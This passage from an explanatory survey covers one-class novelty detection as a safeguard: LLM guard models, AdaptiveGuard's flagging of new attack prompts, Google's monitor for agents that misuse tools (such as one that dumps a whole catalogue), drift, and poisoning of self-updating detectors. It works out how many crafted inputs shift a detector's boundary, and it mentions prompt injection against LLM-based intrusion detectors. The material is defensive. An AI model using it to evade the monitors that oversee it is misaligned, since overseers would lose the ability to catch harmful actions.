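Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's normal data lowered the false alarm rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, while the average detection rate stayed at 44.8%. So few examples could affect a detector fitted to thousands of conversations probably because the Mahalanobis distance is relative to how much normal data vary in each direction. Suppose 50,000 normal conversations have mean 0 and variance 1 in one direction, and Swahili conversations lie at 200. A Swahili conversation then has a squared distance of 40,000. Adding 20 of them to the normal data raises the variance to about 17, which reduces the squared distance of the next one to about 2,400.

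This repair is easy, and Feng and colleagues reasonably suggest that developers could add harmless new kinds of text to the normal data as they appear. But someone has to check that they are harmless, and repeat this for each new language or unfamiliar format. The rate of 7.6% is also well above the target of 1%. Extending the acceptance region towards Swahili could make harmful Swahili conversations look more normal. The guard model might still catch those, but MOOD contains only harmless Swahili conversations, so it cannot be used to test this.

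### Using novelty detection to find new attacks

Yang and colleagues use a novelty detector to collect examples for updating a guard model. Their system, AdaptiveGuard, is built on GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters. It learns average features for ordinary safe and unsafe prompts separately, and flags a new prompt as novel if its Mahalanobis distance from the nearer average exceeds a threshold. Known kinds of harmful prompts are therefore not flagged as novel, and the guard model handles them as usual.

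The system caught 95.5% of 1,050 prompts made with ten attack methods, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged as novel were attacks. These figures imply that it also flagged about 3.5% of the 954 ordinary prompts, although the threshold was meant to flag 1%. Setting the threshold on the training data's scores may partly explain the difference. Attacks made up more than half of the test prompts. If only one prompt in 1,000 were a new attack, fewer than 3% of the flagged prompts would be attacks at the same error rates.

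AdaptiveGuard isn't a pure one-class method, because its training included 17,176 known attack prompts as outliers, a form of outlier exposure. Its ordinary training prompts were all shorter than 100 characters, so it may have recognised some attacks by length alone.

Yang and colleagues updated the guard model on the detected attacks one at a time. After a median of two updates, it reached its best detection rate on other prompts made with the same method, and its performance on ordinary prompts hardly changed. However, every prompt used for updating was a real attack that the detector had caught. In practice, the detector would also flag some harmless prompts. A person would need to label the flagged prompts before each update, or the guard model could learn to block harmless users who write in an unusual way.

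### Monitoring agents

An AI agent acts through tools, so a monitor can examine its actions as well as its text. Google released a preview of such a monitor, Agent Anomaly Detection, to selected customers in September 2026. *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a lightweight statistical check that scans all activity and flags unusual sessions for a language model to examine in detail.

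In one example, an agent looks up a shop's stock. A user asks it for 100 items at a time, and it keeps calling the same tool until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. No single call causes an error or openly breaks a rule, but the session as a whole is unusual. A detector that scored each call separately would probably miss it, so choosing what counts as one input matters as much for agents as choosing features does for images.

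It is unclear what data the statistical check uses to define "unusual", so the product cannot yet be counted as a one-class detector. The product also looks for specific risks, such as misuse of tools, abuse of access rights and endless loops. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*, it works alongside an existing service that watches for known signs of attack, such as connections to known malicious addresses.

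According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, the analysis runs asynchronously on records of each session. The language model can therefore examine a suspicious session without delaying the agent, but the agent may do harm before an alarm arrives. Pogorelec also reports that Google is working on letting customers describe in ordinary language what would be anomalous in their business and test the resulting rules on past activity. These rules would add some of the knowledge about harm that a detector trained only on normal activity lacks.

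## When the method suits open-world deployment

A system deployed in the open world keeps receiving kinds of input that its designers did not anticipate. According to Bendale and Boult's *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014), such a system must mark an unfamiliar input as unknown, get a label for it (normally from a person), and add the new class to those it already recognises. The survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) also treats choosing which unknown inputs to label as a separate task.

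Bendale and Boult's method represents each class by the average of its features and rejects an input that is too far from every average. To add a class, the system only has to store one more average, whereas retraining an image classifier with 1,000 classes took five or six days at the time.

A detector that guards a machine or a network faces the same stream of new inputs, but it should learn only the harmless ones, so that a new kind of attack still raises an alarm after someone has identified it. A one-class detector handles only the first step, noticing that an input is unfamiliar. To be very useful, it needs normal inputs that are compact, well sampled and slow to change, harmful inputs that usually look unusual, and someone who can act on an alarm.

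### Compact and well-sampled normal data

A fixed camera pointed at one piece of equipment is a close to ideal setting for one-class classification. Pulsipher, Coutinho and colleagues (2022) simulated such a sensor for process control in *SAFE-OCC*, using a neural network to turn each camera image into a measurement. Engineers usually design thermocouples and flow meters to return an error signal when they fail, but the network returns a number for any image, however poor.

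The simulated network measured the angle of a swinging pendulum. Only the angle changes much from frame to frame, so a few thousand frames cover normal behaviour well. Pulsipher and colleagues then fitted one-class SVMs to the network's features, so the detector would respond to the same visual patterns as the sensor. One version used features from the first block of layers, which picks up fine detail such as edges, and another used the last block, which picks up larger patterns.

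| Disturbance | Average error of the angle reading | Flagged using first-block features | Flagged using last-block features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Blur | 0.165 | 100% | 0% |
| Shifted camera | 0.750 | 75% | 96% |
| Splattered lens | 0.890 | 100% | 100% |
| Blocked view | 1.092 | 75% | 100% |
| Fog | 1.141 | 100% | 100% |

An error of 2 would mean a reading in exactly the opposite direction. Together the two detectors caught nearly everything, but Pulsipher and colleagues picked this pair after trying 36 versions on the same kinds of disturbance. An engineer with only normal images would not have known that the last-block version misses every blurred frame.

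Adding variety to the normal data can also make the detector worse. Another sensor in the study was trained on both blocked and clear views. Its two detectors flagged only 12% and 38% of the frames from a shifted camera, so together they missed at least half. Yet the average error on those frames was 0.958, compared with 0.060 on clear ones. The acceptance region had grown to include images that the sensor could not read.

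Commands run on business computers are far less compact. Gelman and Bergeron (2025), in *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*, report that the security company Sophos records about 50 million distinct command lines a day. Many rare and complicated commands are harmless. A boundary loose enough to accept them will probably accept many attacks too, but a tighter one will raise false alarms every day.

### Drift

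Normal inputs can shift over time, even when they form a compact set. *Robust Fault Detection with One-Class Training*, by Ifeanyi and Coble, studies the cooling-water pumps at the Hope Creek nuclear plant, where debris sometimes clogs the screens. It compares PCA reconstruction, an autoencoder and a network that, like Deep SVDD, maps healthy data close to a centre. Each sample contains ten days of hourly readings from 69 signals.

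Ifeanyi and Coble compared three methods, all of which performed very well when the training and test samples came from the same year. When they trained the methods on data from 2014 and tested them on data from 2018, PCA did worst and the autoencoder struggled to detect the faults. The third method, a neural network, classified every sample correctly, but only after they adjusted its threshold. An operator in 2018 would have needed recent healthy data to make that adjustment and known faults to check that it had worked.

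The test was also very small, with 18 healthy samples and four faulty ones from 2018. Even with a perfect result on so few samples, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 15%, or the true detection rate as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. Each faulty sample also includes the five days after the maintenance report, so the experiment does not show whether the detector would have given a useful early warning.

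Drift causes false alarms because the detector is still comparing new readings with old data. Suppose normal readings have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a detector flags anything more than 2.576 from zero. Its false alarm rate is 1%. If the mean drifts to 1 while the machine remains healthy, the rate rises to 5.8%. At 2 it is 28%, and at 3 it is 66%.

Drift can also hide faults. If the mean has moved to 2, a faulty reading of −2 is now four standard deviations below normal, but the detector still accepts it. Recomputing the threshold from recent scores would bring the false alarm rate back down, but it would also widen the accepted region on both sides and make misses like this more likely, so the region has to shift with the mean instead.

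### Updating on accepted inputs

One remedy is to keep training on new data. *One-Class Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications* recommends periodic retraining or continuous learning for this reason. Other methods train on a sliding window of recent data or give recent data more weight, though Suk and Kpotufe write that theoretical guarantees for such methods are largely unknown.

Since new inputs arrive unlabelled, a common shortcut is to train on the ones the detector accepts. In the example, let m be the centre of the acceptance region, which starts at 0. After each accepted reading x, the detector updates the centre:

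m ← m + η(x − m)

A small step size η, such as 0.001, averages out the noise. If the mean drifts slowly, the detector still accepts most normal readings, and these move the centre towards the new mean. After a sudden jump to 3, it accepts about a third of normal readings at first, and the centre can still reach the new mean. After a jump to 10, it accepts practically none, so the centre never moves. Someone then has to confirm that the new readings are harmless and restart the detector. Updating on accepted inputs works for gradual change, but not for a new operating mode or a new language, as with the Swahili conversations.

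SONAR, the streaming method described earlier, avoids getting stuck because it also learns from the inputs it flags, but this can make it miss most of a long attack. Suppose its target is to flag at most 1% of records, and an attack makes up 5% of the stream. If the attack lasts long enough for SONAR to converge, it can then flag at most a fifth of the attack records, because flagging more would exceed 1% of the total.

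### Poisoning through updates

An attacker can exploit a detector that learns from the inputs it accepts. Suppose the attacker wants it to accept a reading of 10, which would currently raise an alarm. The attacker can send readings just inside the upper boundary, each of which moves the centre up by 0.001 × 2.576, or about 0.0026. If nothing else arrives, the detector will accept a reading of 10 after about 2,900 of these inputs.

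A detector that weights all past data equally is harder for an attacker to shift. If it has already averaged 10,000 readings, the same attack takes about 168,000 inputs. But the detector would also take much longer to adapt to genuine drift.

Normal readings that arrive during the attack pull the centre back. If the attacker supplies 10% of the inputs, the centre settles only about 0.3 above its starting point. The pull grows with the displacement at first, but weakens once the detector flags many normal readings and stops learning from them. With these numbers, an attacker who supplies more than about 30% of the inputs can move the centre as far as they like. By then the detector is flagging most normal readings, which the operator should notice.

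A nearest-neighbour detector gives no such warning. Suppose it accepts any input within 0.5 of a stored example and stores every input it accepts. If the stored examples reach up to 2.6, an attacker can get it to accept an input at 10 by submitting 15 inputs, each slightly less than 0.5 beyond the last. The old examples stay in storage, so the detector still accepts normal inputs, and normal traffic never removes the examples the attacker added.

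The detector should not update itself on everything it accepts, because attackers could use those inputs to poison it. An operator can delay using new data, inspect a sample first, and limit how much any one user contributes. The operator can also keep a fixed set of known harmful inputs and reject any update that makes the detector start accepting them. These precautions make poisoning slower and easier to notice, but the fixed set cannot protect against unrecorded kinds of attack.

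### Network intrusion

Updating does not help if harmful inputs resemble normal ones from the start. Some network attacks do stand out. The small industrial test network in *One-Class Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications* received packet floods, port scans and repeated password guesses, which all differ clearly from ordinary file transfers. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and opens files that the owner might open is much harder to detect.

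Sommer and Paxson (2010) tried to explain why network operators rarely used machine learning to detect anomalies, despite its commercial success in areas such as product recommendations. They argued that machine learning is good at finding activity similar to what it has seen before, which is different from finding novel attacks. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) emphasises another of their points, that models trained on benchmark data rarely cope with the diversity of real traffic.

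*Rethinking Data-driven Networking with Foundation Models* (2022) offers a more hopeful view. Researchers have since developed methods specifically for out-of-distribution inputs, and factories use machine learning to find defects even though mistakes there are expensive too. But success in factories is weak evidence about networks, because car parts on an assembly line are meant to be identical and network users are not.

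Machine learning is now common in security products. *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning* (2020) lists network anomaly detection and user behaviour analysis among the tools that include it. However, Campos (2026) reports in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* that systems that match traffic against signatures of known attacks remain common. Signatures are precise, but they cannot detect an attack that nobody has described.

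Campos shows that a common way of testing supervised classifiers inflates their published results, many of which are close to perfect. A single attack can generate thousands of similar records, and a random split puts some of them in the training data and the rest in the test data. The table gives the best results for telling attacks from harmless traffic on CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection.

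| Test | F1 | Share of attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.997 | 99.7% |
| Whole attack campaigns held out | 0.596 | 47% |
| Whole campaigns held out, corrected data | 0.949 | 91% |

Errors in the original data evidently explain much of the drop, because the classifiers did far better on a corrected version. Many of the held-out campaigns also used a different tool for a familiar type of attack, which is easier to detect than a new type.

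Performance also suffered when the network changed. When Campos trained classifiers on the 2017 collection and tested them on a similar one from 2018, the best F1 was 0.776. Training on the 2018 data and testing on the 2017 data gave a best F1 of 0.459, although the 2017 data still contained the errors.

One-class detectors have this problem too. Campos cites an earlier experiment in which four unsupervised methods did well within each of the two collections but did worse when moved from one to the other. Their practical advantage is that a company can retrain a one-class detector on its own traffic without needing recorded attacks. The company has to be fairly sure that no intruder was active at the time. Otherwise, Campos warns, the detector may learn the intrusion as part of its baseline.

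### Unusual but harmless

Most unusual inputs may be harmless, even if most attacks look unusual. Gelman and Bergeron say that anomaly detection tends to raise too many false alarms when used to search for malicious commands. They instead used it to find unusual harmless commands and trained a better classifier on those.

The system applied three detectors to a month of Sophos records: an isolation forest, a form of clustering and PCA reconstruction. It then removed near-duplicates and used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to label each remaining command as harmless or malicious. Analysts checked a week of the results and found that almost every command labelled harmless was labelled correctly.

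Adding these commands to the training data of an existing classifier raised its AUC (presumably AUROC) from 0.614 to 0.894 on a benchmark drawn largely from real incidents. A classifier trained on simpler, rule-based labels improved less, from 0.707 to 0.769. Both had already scored above 0.997 on ordinary data from the three weeks after training, so almost none of the improvement would have been visible on that test.

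A version that used fewer resources, sampling 4 million commands a day and using different features, raised the first classifier's AUC to 0.806 but did not improve the second's. The gain seems to depend on finding enough rare commands. In both versions, the final detector is a supervised classifier. It should raise fewer false alarms on rare harmless commands, but it can still miss an attack unlike those in its training data.

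More recent work uses language models for part of the detection itself. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* describes a shift towards detectors that look up reference material and reason about an event. These detectors may be better than a novelty score at judging whether something unusual is harmful. But as the title indicates, an attacker can target them by corrupting the reference material or hiding instructions in the data they read. A language model that labels command lines is also vulnerable, since attackers write some of those commands.

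### What can follow an alarm

An alarm from a one-class detector shows little more than that an input is unusual. A classifier for known attacks can point to a specific response. For example, Campos suggests locking an account after password guessing or limiting traffic during a flood. An unfamiliar input calls for a more general response, and each option has drawbacks.

**Refusing the input** is fast and needs no staff, but harmless users pay for every false alarm. Let p be the share of alarms that are real, L the loss from accepting a harmful input and c the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is worthwhile on average if

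pL > (1 − p)c.

If harmful inputs are so rare that only 1% of alarms are real, acting on every alarm is worthwhile only when the harm prevented by a correct alarm (L) is more than 99 times the harm caused by a false one (c). This may be true for a command that would erase a company's backups, but probably not for an oddly worded question to a chatbot.

**Falling back** means switching to a simpler method that does not depend on the suspect input. In SAFE-OCC, the suggested fallback is manual control by an operator. Pulsipher and colleagues also simulated a controller that used a camera to balance a pole on a moving cart. When they splattered the lens or blocked the view, the detector flagged the images as novel, but the simulation included no fallback, and the pole soon fell. A person could perhaps take over a slow chemical process in time, but not one this fast. A fast system needs an automatic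 fallback, which someone has to build, test and maintain even though it may seldom be used.

Asking a person to check each flagged input is the most flexible response and often the most expensive. Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day and flags 0.1% of them. If each flagged input takes five minutes to check, a day's worth takes about 83 hours, which is a full day's work for more than ten people.

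The quality of the checking can also suffer. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21. Of the survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms and two disagreed. The interviewees attributed most of these to "benign triggers", which are correct alarms about something the organisation has a legitimate reason to allow, such as an outdated program that it still needs. Alahmadi and colleagues therefore recommend alarms that include an explanation and some context. An alarm about a harmless novel input is similar to a benign trigger, because the input is unusual, but a bare novelty score provides no explanation or context.

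They also describe how, in 2013, a newly installed detection tool at the American retailer Target detected malware that would steal customers' card data. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to the security team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is a common choice because frequent false alarms make security teams unwilling to let a tool interrupt the business.

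**Collecting a label** improves later decisions but doesn't protect the system from the current input. The system can accept the input, keep a copy and have someone examine it afterwards. This is reasonable only where one harmful input would do little damage. Once labelled, a harmless input can be added to the normal data and a harmful one can be used to train a classifier for known threats, so the same kind of input needs less attention next time.

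A system can use several of these responses at different thresholds. It might collect labels for mildly unusual inputs, send more unusual ones to a person, and refuse only the most extreme. The choice should also depend on how severe the harm could be, because a high novelty score does not mean an input is dangerous.

### Choosing a design

For most open-world systems, the best starting point is a classifier for known threats alongside a one-class detector. The classifier catches familiar attacks even when they look ordinary, and the detector may catch unfamiliar ones. The guard models discussed earlier performed better with this combination, although they still missed most failures of kinds absent from their training data. Both parts raise false alarms, so the system needs a single limit on the combined total.

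A one-class detector makes sense on its own when there are almost no examples of harm and normal behaviour is narrow, as with the camera and the pendulum. If the system also has to name the known classes, it can put a one-class detector in front of a multi-class classifier. Neither design can reliably stop an adversary who can imitate normal inputs exactly.

| Design | Data it needs | What it misses | Where it fits |
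|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-class classifier alone | Labelled examples of every known class | Inputs from unknown classes, which usually receive a known label | Closed settings where new classes are rare or mistakes are cheap |
| One-class detector alone | Plenty of clean, current normal data, plus some held out to set the threshold | Harmful inputs that look normal, and attacks that it has learned as normal | Stable machines and fixed cameras, with few recorded faults and a workable response to alarms |
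| Classifier for known threats | Labelled harmful inputs and varied harmless ones | New kinds of harm, and sometimes new versions of old kinds | High-volume services where most harm repeats and false alarms are costly |
| Known-threat classifier with a one-class detector | Both of the above, plus labels for a selection of flagged inputs | Harmful inputs that resemble normal ones and no known threat | Systems that expect new threats and have the staff or automated checks to examine alarms |
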